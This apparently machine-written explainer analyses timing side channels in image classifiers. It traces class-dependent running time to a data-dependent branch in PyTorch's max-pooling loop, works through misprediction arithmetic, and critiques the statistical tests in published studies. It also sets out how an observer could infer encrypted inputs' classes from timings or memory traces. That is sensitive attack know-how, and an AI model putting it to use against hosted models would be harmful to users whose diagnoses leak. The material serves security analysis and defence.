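# Timing Side Channels in Deep Learning Inference: How Running Time Reveals the Predicted Class

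## How a hosted image classifier runs and what its running time can give away

A timing side channel lets an observer infer information about secret data from how long a computation takes. Attackers first used side channels to recover cryptographic keys, and researchers later applied the same methods to machine learning models, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). Image classifiers can have a timing side channel because some of the code that runs them takes slightly longer on some images than on others, and the difference can correlate with the class that the model assigns.

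A clinic without the machines to run a large neural network can send each scan over an encrypted connection to a provider's server, where a classifier picks one diagnosis from a fixed list and returns it. A model that answers clients' queries from a provider's server is a hosted model, and research papers call this arrangement machine learning as a service, or MLaaS. *Privado* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) starts from nearly the same case, in which a company wants to sell hospitals the use of its radiology model and the hospitals want to keep their images private. *Whispering MLaaS* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2023), the main study of class-dependent timing, describes a Covid-19 facility that submits all its patients' data once a day and gets back a positive or negative status for each.

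Encryption hides the scan and the answer from an observer who can only time the server's jobs, but it does not change how long the server works on each scan. If scans that show a disease take a few microseconds longer on average than scans that do not, an observer with enough timings can tell the two groups apart and infer probable diagnoses. Whether this is possible depends on the classifier's arithmetic and how programmers coded it.

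### The layers of a convolutional network

A digital image is a grid of numbers, with three numbers per pixel if it is in colour. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes this grid through a series of layers, each of which computes new grids from the ones before. Programmers usually take the layers from a deep learning framework such as PyTorch, which Meta developed and which supplies each kind of layer as a library routine, or operator.

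A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a feature map, with large values where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge. A 3×3 filter that visits all 1,024 positions of a 32×32 image with three colour channels needs 9 × 3 × 1,024 = 27,648 multiplications, whatever the picture shows. An activation function usually follows the convolution. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

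Pooling layers then shrink the feature maps. A window moves across the map and produces one number per position. The size of the window and the length of its step, the stride, determine how much smaller the output is, and padding adds rows and columns of zeros at the edges where a designer wants a particular output size. Max pooling outputs the largest number in each window and average pooling outputs the mean. Shukla and colleagues illustrate max pooling with a 4×4 map, a 2×2 window and a stride of 2, so that the windows do not overlap:

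```
56   6 |  1   7
 2   5 |  0   9
-------+-------
 7   4 | 32  21
 9  12 |  3   8
```

Max pooling reduces this map to 56 and 9 in the top row and 12 and 32 in the bottom row. Average pooling would give 17.25 and 4.25 in the top row and 8 and 16 in the bottom row. A program computes an average by adding four numbers and dividing, whatever their values, but it has to compare the numbers to find the maximum.

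The network has fully connected layers near its end, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. The last of these layers produces a score for each class. The softmax function converts the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and a provider may send the client only that label.

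The network that Shukla and colleagues built for their own experiments has six convolution layers, with max-pooling layers after the second and fourth. Two fully connected layers of 128 and 64 neurons follow, then softmax. The pooling windows measure 3×3 and move two steps at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap.

### Branches and what they cost

Differences in running time between images of the same size come from the code, mostly from its "if" statements, rather than from the mathematics of these layers.

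Compilers often translate an "if" into a conditional jump, an instruction that sends the processor to one of two places in the program depending on a test. The jump is a data-dependent branch if the test depends on the values being processed. Grover and colleagues point to one in the ReLU operator of Torch, an older framework from which PyTorch descends. The code compares each number with a threshold and overwrites it only if it is at or below the threshold, so an image that produces many negative numbers causes many overwrites. PyTorch's max pooling contains a similar branch, which stores a new maximum whenever it reaches a larger number in the window.

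Running time varies not only with the amount of work but also with how the processor handles conditional jumps. A modern processor handles each instruction in stages and keeps many in progress at once, in what is called a pipeline. When it reaches a conditional jump, it cannot yet determine which instructions come next. Fog (2024) explains in *The microarchitecture of Intel, AMD, and VIA CPUs* that the processor uses the record of earlier jumps to predict the more probable path and starts executing it provisionally. If the prediction is right, work continues without a pause; otherwise, the processor discards the provisional work and starts again on the other path.

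Fog measured the penalty at 15 to 20 clock cycles on Intel's Haswell and Skylake processors, which Shukla and colleagues used. Newer chips still have it. *Simplicity Scales* (Sampson, Saito and Chan, 2026) cites Fog's measurements of 17 to 21 cycles for Intel's Ice Lake and about 19 for the first two generations of AMD's Zen. At four billion cycles per second, 15 to 20 cycles take about four to five nanoseconds.

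How often the processor incurs this penalty depends on the data. Fog gives a misprediction rate of about 1 percent for a branch that randomly goes the less common way one time in a hundred. The rate is 11 percent at one time in ten and 50 percent at an even split. A regularly repeating pattern causes few or no mispredictions once the predictor has recorded it. Two inputs can therefore send the program down the same side of a branch equally often but take different times to process, because the branch follows a regular pattern for only one of them.

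A few nanoseconds would be hard to notice, but an operator may run the same branch tens of thousands of times per image. Consider 32 feature maps of 32×32 numbers, 32,768 in all, and two images whose misprediction rates on these numbers differ by one percentage point. That comes to about 328 extra mispredictions, or between 1.2 and 1.6 microseconds at the same clock speed. (The one point is an assumption for the sake of the sum, not a measurement.)

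Ordinary programs also take different amounts of time on different inputs. Insertion sort makes one comparison per element on a list that is already in order and many more on a list in reverse, and *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2020) warns that sorting time may let an attacker infer the order of the elements. Branch mispredictions can outweigh the time saved by making fewer comparisons. In *Analysis of Algorithms for Permutations Biased by Their Number of Records* (2016), a method that finds the smallest and largest numbers in an array with the fewest possible comparisons is slower than a simpler method on randomly ordered arrays, because it causes more mispredictions.

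Running times also vary for reasons unrelated to the input, such as other programs competing for the processor, so a single slow run proves little. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, therefore defines timing leakage through repeated runs. A function runs many times on input p and many times on input q, and its running time leaks information about which input it received exactly when the two distributions of times differ statistically.

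### Constant-time code

To prevent this kind of leak, cryptographers require constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secret values. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) gives the standard formal definition. A program's leakage trace is the record of every memory address it reads or writes and the outcome of every conditional jump. The program's input is divided into a public part p and a secret part s. A deterministic program is constant-time if trace(p, s) = trace(p, s′) for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′.

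For the clinic's classifier, the dimensions of the scan could count as public and its pixels as secret. A plain convolution loop satisfies the definition because it visits the same addresses in the same order for every scan. A ReLU implemented with a branch violates it if two scans differ in the sign of even one number in a feature map.

Conoly and colleagues stress that the rule concerns the flow of data, not measured time. Constant-time code can run slower on a busy machine, but the delay does not depend on the secret. Even when addresses and jumps are independent of the secret, running time may still depend on it, because some processor instructions take longer with some numbers than with others. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) therefore also excludes secret operands for such instructions. The usual replacement for a secret-dependent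 branch is a conditional move, which selects between two values without a jump. Programmers cannot rely on the compiler to produce one, because compilers may turn careful source code back into a branch, a problem that *Breaking Bad* (2024) examines in cryptographic libraries.

Cryptographers accept all this because the leaks have caused damage. A key is short and a server may use it millions of times, so small hints add up. Conoly and colleagues mention padding-oracle attacks, in which an attacker submits altered ciphertexts and learns about the plaintext from how the server responds. Differences in response time have been enough for such attacks even when the server did not deliberately reveal the result of decryption.

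Shukla and colleagues observe that library designers, by contrast, usually optimise for performance without much thought for constant time. Their users want fast training and fast answers, and a branch that skips an unnecessary assignment seems to save time. Whoever runs the server tends to be responsible for the consequences. In its security guidance for TorchServe, a program for hosting models, PyTorch says that operators who run several models with shared memory are responsible for keeping them apart, and it lists tenant isolation and hardware attacks among the concerns.

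### Class leakage and two other kinds of secret

Shukla and colleagues coined the term class leakage for side-channel information that lets an observer tell apart inputs of different classes without seeing the input or the output. An observer who sees two clusters of running times still needs a reference, such as timings of images with known classes, to work out which class each cluster represents. Class leakage does not reveal the image itself, but in the clinic's case this offers little protection because the class is the diagnosis.

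Evidence that an image's class shows up in low-level behaviour predates the PyTorch work. Grover and colleagues recorded which memory addresses the ReLU layers accessed and trained a simple classifier on those records. It identified the class of encrypted inputs with 97 percent accuracy for handwritten digits and 71 percent for small colour photographs, using models that were themselves 99 and 79 percent accurate. This worked because images of the same class tend to activate similar sets of neurons. But their attacker controlled the server's operating system and saw a detailed trace, and the study excluded timing channels. A running time combines thousands of branch outcomes into a single number, and the trace result doesn't show how much information about the class remains in that number.

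Side channels can also expose a model's design or its training data, and the harm falls on different people. The provider may have spent a great deal of money on the design, meaning the model's layers and weights. If the training data leaks, an attacker might find out that a particular patient's record was in it. Class leakage exposes the input that a user submits to a finished model, and does not directly concern the design or the training data. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) divides the field into attacks on architecture, parameters and inputs, with both training data and users' data counted as inputs.

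Most earlier side-channel attacks on neural networks tried to recover the network's design. Mohammadi and colleagues describe one, Cache Telepathy, in which a program on the victim's processor monitored calls to matrix-multiplication routines and reduced the possible architectures for VGG-16, a well-known network, from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16. *Leaky Nets* (2021) lists only a few attempts to recover the input, and notes that researchers had demonstrated them only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

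### The two image collections

The PyTorch timing experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two public collections of labelled photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. Every image in both collections is 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, so differences in running time cannot come from image size.

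Researchers who look for class leakage compare classes two at a time. With n classes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for CIFAR-10 and 4,950 for CIFAR-100. Krizhevsky sorts the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five, such as trees, and 200 of the 4,950 pairs consist of two classes from the same group, such as maple and oak. A medical test with a positive and a negative result has only one pair, and neither dataset contains medical images, so a high count of separable pairs in CIFAR does not show whether the clinic's two groups of scans would differ in running time.

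## Why max pooling takes longer on some inputs than on others

A max-pooling operator checks every number in every window, so it makes the same number of comparisons for any two images of the same size. But how often it stores a new maximum depends on the image. Shukla and colleagues traced most of the class-dependent variation in PyTorch's running time to this difference, which arises in four lines of C++ in MaxPoolKernel.cpp.

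### The loop that finds the maximum

For each window the operator keeps two variables: `maxval`, the largest value so far, and `maxindex`, the position of that value in the feature map. It goes through the window row by row, loads each number into `val` and its position into `index`, and runs this code:

```
if ((val > maxval) || std::isnan(val)) {
  maxval = val;
  maxindex = index;
}
```

The first line contains two tests joined by "or". One checks whether the new number is strictly larger than the current maximum, so an equal number fails. The other checks for "not a number" (NaN), a special value that results from operations such as zero divided by zero. Kozuki (2019), in *Question about AdaptiveMaxPooling implementation*, asked on PyTorch's forum why the loop accepts NaN as a maximum. The second test preserves NaNs. Any "greater than" comparison involving NaN is false, so without this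 test the pooling layer would discard them and hide a fault from earlier in the network.

A classifier that works properly produces no NaNs, so the second test never succeeds, but it still takes some time. C++ runs the second test only if the first fails, so a number that does not set a new maximum goes through one more check than a number that does.

The two assignments inside the braces make up one running-maximum update. The framework needs the stored position only in training, to send corrections back to the largest number in the window, but this routine also stores it during prediction. Compiled code normally jumps past both assignments if the tests fail and runs them without jumping if one succeeds, which is why Shukla and colleagues call updates "branch not taken" instructions.

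The starting value of `maxval` also affects the number of updates. Supermodel's *cpu_adaptive_max_pool2d Class*, automatically generated documentation for PyTorch's code, shows a closely related pooling routine that starts `maxval` at minus infinity. The older code that Kozuki posted starts it at the most negative finite number. With either value, the first number in a window almost always triggers an update, so a 3×3 window has between one and nine updates.

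### Counting the updates

In the 4×4 map used earlier to illustrate pooling, every window takes four comparisons, but the number of updates varies. The first window (56, 6, 2, 5) and the last (32, 21, 3, 8) need one update each because their largest number comes first. The other two (1, 7, 0, 9 and 7, 4, 9, 12) need three each.

In a 3×3 window, nine numbers in rising order cause nine updates to the running maximum, while the same numbers in falling order cause one. Nine zeros also cause one update, because the later zeros are not greater than the first. Shukla and colleagues show four example windows that cause two, three, four and five updates.

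Most windows are neither sorted nor empty. In Shukla and colleagues' network, ReLU comes before each pooling layer, so a pooling window contains only zeros and positive numbers. Suppose k of the nine numbers are positive and all different, the other 9 − k are zero, and every order is equally likely.

Consider the positive numbers first. The jth positive number that the program reaches causes an update exactly when it is the largest of the first j, which has probability 1/j. Zeros in between make no difference, because any positive number exceeds them. The positive numbers therefore cause 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k updates on average, a sum that mathematicians call the harmonic number H_k. A zero causes an update only if it is the very first number in the window, because `maxval` is at least zero from then on. The probability of that is (9 − k)/9. Together:

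expected updates = H_k + (9 − k)/9

| Positive numbers in the window (k) | Expected updates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.83 |

The count rises quickly with the first few positive numbers, then levels off. Adding one more to a window that already has k of them raises the count by 1/(k + 1) − 1/9, which is already small at k = 6 and exactly zero at k = 8. Under these assumptions, two images differ in their total mainly because one has more windows with few or no positive numbers.

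### From updates to microseconds

The total depends on the number of windows. If the convolutions pad their inputs so that the feature maps stay at 32×32, and the pooling layer adds no padding of its own, a 3×3 window that moves two steps at a time fits 15 times in each direction. The first pooling layer receives 32 maps, which makes 15 × 15 × 32 = 7,200 windows. (Two 3×3 convolutions without padding would shrink the maps to 28×28 and leave 5,408 windows, a quarter fewer.)

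An image whose windows each contain six positive numbers causes 0.894 more updates per window than an image whose windows each contain one, or roughly 6,400 more in the whole layer. If each update takes one clock cycle, the difference is 1.6 microseconds at four billion cycles per second. If each takes 20 cycles, the upper end of the misprediction penalty on the processors in the study, the difference is 32 microseconds.

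Shukla and colleagues plotted the running times of 2,000 images from each CIFAR-10 class on an axis from about 0.66 to 0.82 milliseconds per image. A difference of 1.6 microseconds is 0.2 percent of a typical time of 0.74 milliseconds, and 32 microseconds is about 4 percent.

These figures are hypothetical. One positive number against six is a large contrast, and averages over whole classes probably differ by less. The calculation also assumes that one processor core does all the work. The routine that Supermodel documents divides the feature maps among several threads, and four cores sharing the work evenly would cut the time difference to about a quarter.

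Under the same assumptions, the largest possible difference is between maps that are all zeros and maps with no zeros. They differ by about 13,200 updates, or 66 microseconds at 20 cycles per update. The plot's axis spans 160 microseconds, so that range must include a good deal of variation from other causes.

Chance differences in order nearly cancel out over so many windows. For nine different positive numbers in random order, the standard deviation of the number of updates is 1.14 per window. Over 7,200 independent windows it would be about 96 updates, compared with a difference of 6,400. Neighbouring windows share numbers, so they are not quite independent, but the conclusion would hold even if the spread were much larger.

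### How the class affects the count

The class affects the number of updates only through the feature maps, and photographs of the same kind of object tend to share the patterns that filters pick out. In a photograph of an airplane against a clear sky, an edge filter produces the same value everywhere over the sky, either zero after ReLU or some positive constant. Each window there causes one update, because equal values do not trigger another. A frog on gravel would produce uneven values nearly everywhere and often two or three updates per window. Airplanes might therefore cause fewer updates on average than frogs, although an airplane among broken clouds could easily cause more than a particular frog.

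The order of the values also matters, and the values in real feature maps are not randomly ordered. A window whose rows all read 1, 2, 3 causes three updates, while its mirror image, whose rows all read 3, 2, 1, causes one. A photograph and its reflection can therefore take different times, even though most people would give them the same label.

Shukla and colleagues argue in general terms that the number of updates correlates with the image because the pooling layer's input is a transformed version of that image. This explains why the count should vary from image to image, but whether it varies consistently between classes has to be tested experimentally.

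### Timing each layer separately

To find the source of the differences, Shukla and colleagues read the clock after every layer of their network and tested, for each layer, how many of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes had distinguishable running times. The first max-pooling layer separated 43 pairs and the second separated 40, more than any other layer. (One passage in the study, carried over from the Shukla and colleagues preprint of 2022, says that these layers separated every pair. The lower figures come from the later comparison with a repaired operator.)

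With the same padding, the second layer has 7 × 7 × 32 = 1,568 windows, about a fifth as many as the first, so the difference between having one and six positive numbers per window shrinks to about 1,400 updates. The layer still separated 40 pairs, which suggests that feature maps deeper in the network differ more by class, that the measurements could pick up differences of a few microseconds or less, or both.

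As a control, the researchers replaced max pooling with average pooling, which has no such "if" statement. The average-pooling layers separated fewer than half of the pairs. Since the images and the arrangement of layers stayed the same, the difference probably comes from the pooling operator.

Shukla and colleagues go too far in concluding that average pooling does not leak. They equate anything below half with random guessing, but they counted a pair as distinguishable only if it passed a strict t-test, which two identical distributions should almost never do. A layer that doesn't leak should therefore separate close to zero pairs, and average pooling separated 20.

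Running times in other layers also separated some pairs of classes. In a version of the network trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect the training data, the convolution layers separated 18 pairs on average, the ReLU layers 12 and the fully connected layers 20. A convolution performs the same multiplications for every image, so the number of multiplications can't explain its 18 pairs. The data may have affected the hardware in some other way, or the state of the machine may have changed between the measurements of one class and the next. Whatever the cause, it could also have contributed to the max-pooling results. The jump from about 20 pairs to 40 or more is therefore better evidence that max pooling's running time depends on the class than the 43 pairs alone.

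The importance of a leaky layer also depends on its share of the total running time. Pooling took almost 25 percent of the time in this network, or about 185 microseconds out of 0.74 milliseconds, second to convolution at more than 50 percent. A difference of 32 microseconds would be a sizeable part of the pooling time and would still be visible in the time for the whole image. The same leak would be harder to detect in a network that spends a much smaller share of its time on pooling, because variations in the other layers would obscure it more.

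The researchers tested the mechanism most directly by taking one image from each class, counting the updates it caused in both pooling layers, and checking for every pair of classes whether the image with more updates also had the longer median time. It did for 44 of 45 pairs in the first layer. In the second layer it did for most pairs, though fewer than in the first, and some pairs were too close to rank.

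Shukla and colleagues call the two quantities "directly proportional", but the comparison tests only whether they rank the images in the same order. The 45 pairs all come from ten images, so they are not independent. Agreement on at least 44 pairs means the two rankings are identical or differ by one swap of neighbours. Only ten of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are that close to a given one, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is good evidence that an image with more updates takes longer. It is weak evidence about differences between classes, because one image of an airplane cannot show how airplanes in general differ from frogs.

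### Assignments or mispredicted branches

Shukla and colleagues attribute the extra time to the additional assignments, but a modern processor can copy two values in about a cycle, often alongside other work. A mispredicted jump takes 15 to 20 cycles on the same machines. The NaN check also weakens their explanation, because a number that causes no update has to pass through that check instead. A falling window has one update and eight NaN checks, while a rising window has nine updates and no NaN checks. If the compiled program follows the source closely, the rising window requires only slightly more work than the falling one, and could even require less.

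Mispredictions would account for the timings more easily. Suppose an ideal predictor has learned how often each position in the window leads to an update. It predicts the first position correctly because that position always leads to an update. At any later position, an update happens only if the number is the largest so far, which has a probability of at most one half. The best prediction there is "no update", which is wrong whenever an update happens. The expected number of mispredictions per window is therefore the expected number of updates minus one, which is 0.89 with one positive number and 1.78 with six. Under these assumptions, each extra update adds one misprediction, as in the 20-cycle figure above.

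Real predictors also use the outcomes of recent jumps. This does not help with nine different numbers in random order, because whether one position sets a new maximum is statistically independent of whether the earlier ones did. It could help on real feature maps, where neighbouring windows overlap and patterns repeat. The penalty per update may then be lower.

The study cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict that images with more updates take longer, and its repaired loop replaces the "if" and makes the number of assignments constant at the same time. Shukla and colleagues describe ten distinct clusters of times, one per class, on a plot 160 microseconds wide. If even a contrast as large as the one between one and six positive numbers changed the time by only 1.6 microseconds, or one percent of that width, ten clusters could hardly be distinct. This suggests that mispredictions,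 or some further cause, explain the differences better than the assignments do.

A fairly simple, direct experiment would time the operator on long runs of rising windows, long runs of falling windows, and the same numbers in random order. A predictor can learn the first two patterns. The time difference between rising and falling windows would therefore measure the time spent on assignments minus the time spent on NaN checks. Any extra time for the random order that its number of updates doesn't explain would come from mispredictions. Most processors can also count mispredicted jumps directly.

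Removing an assignment or two would not help if the processor still had to predict a jump that depends on the image. The amount of leakage would also vary between processors with different branch predictors, even if they ran the same program on the same images.

### Other operators with data-dependent branches

Four years before the preprint, Grover and colleagues listed max pooling among the operators whose behaviour depends on the input. In Torch, PyTorch's predecessor, they repeatedly found a pattern they named "assign-or-nothing", in which the code tests the data and assigns a value only if the test succeeds.

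Of Torch's 18 activation functions, 15 had the pattern, including ReLU and many of its variants. The older sigmoid and tanh functions did not, because they apply one formula to every number. All three of Torch's max-pooling routines, for one-, two- and three-dimensional data, had the pattern. Convolutions, fully connected layers, batch normalisation (which rescales numbers by fixed amounts) and average pooling did not. Matrix multiplication, which is the same for any input, made up an estimated 90 percent or more of the computation.

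Softmax does the same work for every input, but finding the highest score at the end of the network takes a loop much like the one in max pooling. This loop depends on the predicted class more directly than any other. If the first of ten classes has the highest score, the search makes exactly one update. If the last class does and the other scores are in random order, it makes 3.83 updates on average. The difference is only 2.83 updates per image, or about 14 nanoseconds at 20 cycles per update. Max pooling repeats its loop thousands of times, so a much weaker dependence on the class can produce a much larger difference in time.

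Grover and colleagues built an attack on this pattern using memory accesses, not time. Their target ran inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the server's operating system cannot read, but the operating system still decides how much physical memory the enclave gets. If it allows only one page (a fixed-size block) at a time, every access to a different page causes a fault that includes the page number. For some of these accesses, the page number is enough to tell whether the assignment in the ReLU loop ran.

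The attacker uses such a trace to record a 1 or a 0 for each neuron in the last ReLU layer. It collects these lists for up to 10,000 of its own labeled inputs, then trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the lists to predict the class of someone else's input. This procedure achieved 97 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 71 percent on CIFAR-10, which are best-case results for an attacker with access to the complete trace of memory addresses.

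The trace contains far more information than a running time. A layer of 64 neurons can produce 2⁶⁴ different lists of ones and zeros but only 65 different totals, and timing gives at best a noisy measure of the total. Timing therefore can't distinguish two classes that activate different neurons in equal numbers, even though their traces differ. Grover and colleagues used only the last one or two layers to limit the number of inputs to their classifier, and they attribute its accuracy to the last layer reflecting the class most closely. The pooling layers in the PyTorch study come earlier in the network, so they may reflect the class less closely.

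### Which PyTorch code still has the branch

Shukla and colleagues timed PyTorch 1.9.1 and reported the problem to Meta on 16 January 2022. On 14 February Meta acknowledged "a valid issue which the team may make changes based on" but paid no reward. In more recent source code, at least some of PyTorch's pooling routines still have the branch, and others avoid it for speed.

The clearest case is adaptive max pooling, in which the programmer specifies the output size and the operator computes the windows. The routine on Supermodel's page, taken from a copy of PyTorch made in March 2026, contains the same "if" with the same two tests. Supermodel's *cpu_adaptive_max_pool3d Class* shows the same branch in the version for three-dimensional data, such as stacks of scan slices.

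Both routines are for PyTorch's default memory layout, called contiguous, which stores one complete feature map after another. PyTorch also supports a channels-last layout, which stores the values of all feature maps at one position side by side. This lets a processor load values from several maps at once as a vector, and the code for this layout is quite different.

Supermodel's *scalar_t Class* documents the channels-last version of adaptive max pooling from the same copy. The program compares a vector of new values with a vector of current maxima to produce a mask, which has all ones where the new value should replace the current maximum and all zeros elsewhere. A blend instruction uses the mask to select the values, and a second one does the same for the positions. The program writes the results back whether or not anything has changed, so the number of stores is constant and there is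 no jump to mispredict. The reduced-precision version, also in Supermodel's documentation, works the same way.

If the number of maps is not a multiple of the vector length, a few values are left over. The code handles these with C++'s conditional expression, `mask ? val : maxval`, which a compiler can turn into either a selection or a jump. With 32 maps and vectors of eight numbers, no values would be left over.

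The evidence on ordinary max pooling, the operator in the 2022 and 2023 experiments, is less direct. Supermodel's *is_nan Class* describes a helper function in an April 2026 copy of MaxPoolKernel.cpp, the file that Shukla and colleagues identified. The function checks whether a value is NaN and skips the check for integers. This suggests that the pooling code still treats NaN as a special case, but it doesn't show whether the loop branches, because a masked loop would also need the check.

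The change history shows that ordinary max pooling has separate routines for the two layouts. PyTorch's *add channels last for MaxPool2d (#48917)* lists a vectorised forward pass among its changes, and the developers later replaced the proposal with PyTorch's *add channels last for MaxPool2d (#56361)*. In speed tests from PyTorch's *add Half support for maxpool on CPU (#98819)*, pooling 56 maps of 264×264 numbers with a 3×3 window on a 28-core processor took 4.13 milliseconds in the contiguous layout and 0.85 in channels-last. A batch of 32 smaller images took 22.4 and 5.4 milliseconds.

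We would expect a gap of four or five times if the contiguous routine processed numbers one at a time and the channels-last routine processed them in vectors, although the layout itself also affects speed. The branching loop therefore probably still runs in the default layout but not in channels-last. Inspecting the compiled program would confirm this. A provider who switches to channels-last to save time may therefore remove most of this leak without knowing it exists.

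Less is known about graphics processors (GPUs), on which many providers run their models. Shukla and colleagues took their measurements with a version of PyTorch that runs only on ordinary processors, and GPU pooling runs different code. One old example, *pool_op_rtc_gpu.cc* in Debian's copy of the PyTorch 1.7.1 source, has no explicit branch. It belongs to Caffe2, a framework that merged into PyTorch. The code calls a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and it does not record a position.

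PyTorch's *Remove overload of GPU max_pool3d with kernel_width* corrected how several of PyTorch's own GPU routines handled NaN and infinity, after developers found that two supposedly identical versions of one routine differed. For models that store their numbers as small integers, PyTorch's *[quant][core][gpu] Implemented max pooling 2D using cudnn (#74673)* passes two-dimensional max pooling to Nvidia's cuDNN library, so PyTorch's source does not show how cuDNN finds the maximum.

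Even a GPU routine with the same "if" would probably leak timing information differently. A GPU runs threads in groups, typically of 32 on Nvidia's chips, that execute the same instruction together. If one thread in a group needs an update, the other threads wait while it is carried out. The running time would then depend on how many steps include at least one update in the group, rather than on the total number of updates. The extra time per step can't be estimated from the penalty for mispredicted jumps on ordinary processors.

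## How a timing difference between classes is measured and tested

Most of the evidence that PyTorch's running time depends on the class comes from counting distinguishable class pairs, which are pairs whose timing distributions differ according to a stated statistical test. Shukla and colleagues used one test in their preprint and another in the journal version, and the two tests produce very different counts by chance alone. The order of the measurements also matters, because a computer can slow down for reasons unrelated to the image.

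### From one image to a set of timings

Shukla and colleagues timed the forward pass, the computation that turns an image into class scores. They read Python's `perf_counter()`, a clock any ordinary user account can call, just before the first convolution and again after the output layer, then subtracted. The measurement excludes loading the image and sending the answer. They placed the timer inside the model's own code, which another client of the server could not do.

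The researchers timed P images per class N times each, which gives P × N timings per class. They do not report the values of N and P used for the pair counts. When they later trained a classifier on such timings, they timed 100 images per class 500 times each, for 50,000 timings per class.

The scripts that Shukla and colleagues published with the journal version run the program on a single processor core, so the cores do not share the pooling work. The scripts also flush the processor's caches and pipeline before timing each class, so that every class starts from the same state.

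Timings have a long upper tail because the operating system sometimes interrupts the program. If one of 500 runs takes 10 milliseconds instead of 0.74, the mean rises by about 18 microseconds, while the median hardly changes. The preprint therefore compares medians. The journal version's pair counts use a test on means, so interruptions can affect them more.

### The t-test and the pair counts

The t-statistic divides the difference between two means by the uncertainty of that difference:

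t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the mean times of the two classes, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of timings. In the journal version, Shukla and colleagues call a pair of classes distinguishable if |t| exceeds 4.5, a common threshold in tests of cryptographic hardware.

If two classes had the same timing distribution and all timings were independent, |t| would exceed 4.5 in about seven of a million comparisons. The expected number of false positives would be 0.0003 among the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and 0.03 among the 4,950 in CIFAR-100. The threshold is therefore strict enough for thousands of comparisons if the timings are independent.

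On a machine with an Intel Xeon processor, the small custom network separated 42 of 45 pairs in CIFAR-10 and 4,222 of 4,950 in CIFAR-100. On an Intel i7 it separated 37 and 3,265. The researchers also tested five well-known networks, and the Xeon results varied a good deal:

| Network | CIFAR-10 pairs (of 45) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom network | 42 | 93% | 85% |
| VGG19 | 34 | 76% | 55% |
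| DenseNet121 | 33 | 73% | 71% |
| AlexNet | 29 | 64% | 65% |
| SqueezeNet | 29 | 64% | 74% |
| ResNet50 | 25 | 56% | 86% |

These counts are all far above the near-zero counts that chance would produce with independent timings. But they do not follow the pattern expected if max pooling were the only cause. In their standard designs, VGG19 has five max-pooling layers and ResNet50 has one, yet in CIFAR-100 ResNet50 separated the most pairs and VGG19 the fewest. In CIFAR-10, VGG19 separated more pairs than ResNet50.

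Shukla and colleagues attribute the spread to noise from the computations in other layers. That could explain a low count for one network but doesn't easily explain why the order reverses between the two datasets. When they retrained ResNet50 with differential privacy, it separated 43 pairs in CIFAR-10 instead of 25. Retraining changes the feature maps, so some change is plausible, but with a jump that large, it's also unclear how much a count would vary if someone repeated the measurement.

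### The preprint's rule and its chance level

In the preprint, Shukla and colleagues used a different rule. They repeated the whole measurement in M separate runs and counted the runs in which the first class had the larger median. They called the pair indistinguishable if that count was within one of M/2, and distinguishable otherwise. By this rule, 43 and 4,767 pairs were distinguishable for the custom network on the Xeon, and 41 and 4,273 on the i7.

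The margin of one is a problem because it stays the same however large M is. If two classes have identical timing distributions, each run is like the toss of a fair coin, and D equals k with probability C(M, k)/2ᴹ, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of M. With ten runs, D is 4, 5 or 6 with probability (210 + 252 + 210)/1,024, or 66 percent, so the other 34 percent of identical pairs count as distinguishable.

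| Runs (M) | Identical pairs that pass | Expected in CIFAR-10 (of 45) | Expected in CIFAR-100 (of 4,950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 15.5 | 1,702 |
| 20 | 50% | 22.7 | 2,492 |
| 100 | 76% | 34.4 | 3,784 |

More runs make the rule worse, because the typical deviation of D from M/2 grows with the square root of M. At 100 runs, this deviation is already 5. A rule as strict as |t| > 4.5 would require D to differ from 50 by at least 23.

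The preprint doesn't state M for this test, but its other results hint at the value. In the network trained with differential privacy, the convolution, ReLU and fully connected layers separated 21, 22 and 19 pairs on average. Chance alone would produce 19 to 22 pairs if M were between 14 and 18, so those layers may not have leaked anything the test could detect. The custom network's 43 pairs are well above chance for any M in the table, which is evidence of a systematic difference, though weaker evidence than "43 of 45" suggests.

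The journal version's claim that a count below 50 percent means random guessing is probably left over from this rule. The claim would be about right with 20 runs, but it does not apply to the t-test. The share of separable pairs also does not measure how well anyone could guess a class, because a random guess among ten classes is right 10 percent of the time, whatever the pair count.

### Significant differences that hardly matter

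A t-statistic grows with the number of timings even if the difference between the classes stays the same. Suppose that two classes differ by 2 microseconds on average and that the timings of each have a standard deviation of 20 microseconds. With 2,000 timings per class, t is 3.2 and the pair fails the test, but with 50,000 per class, t is 15.8 and the pair passes.

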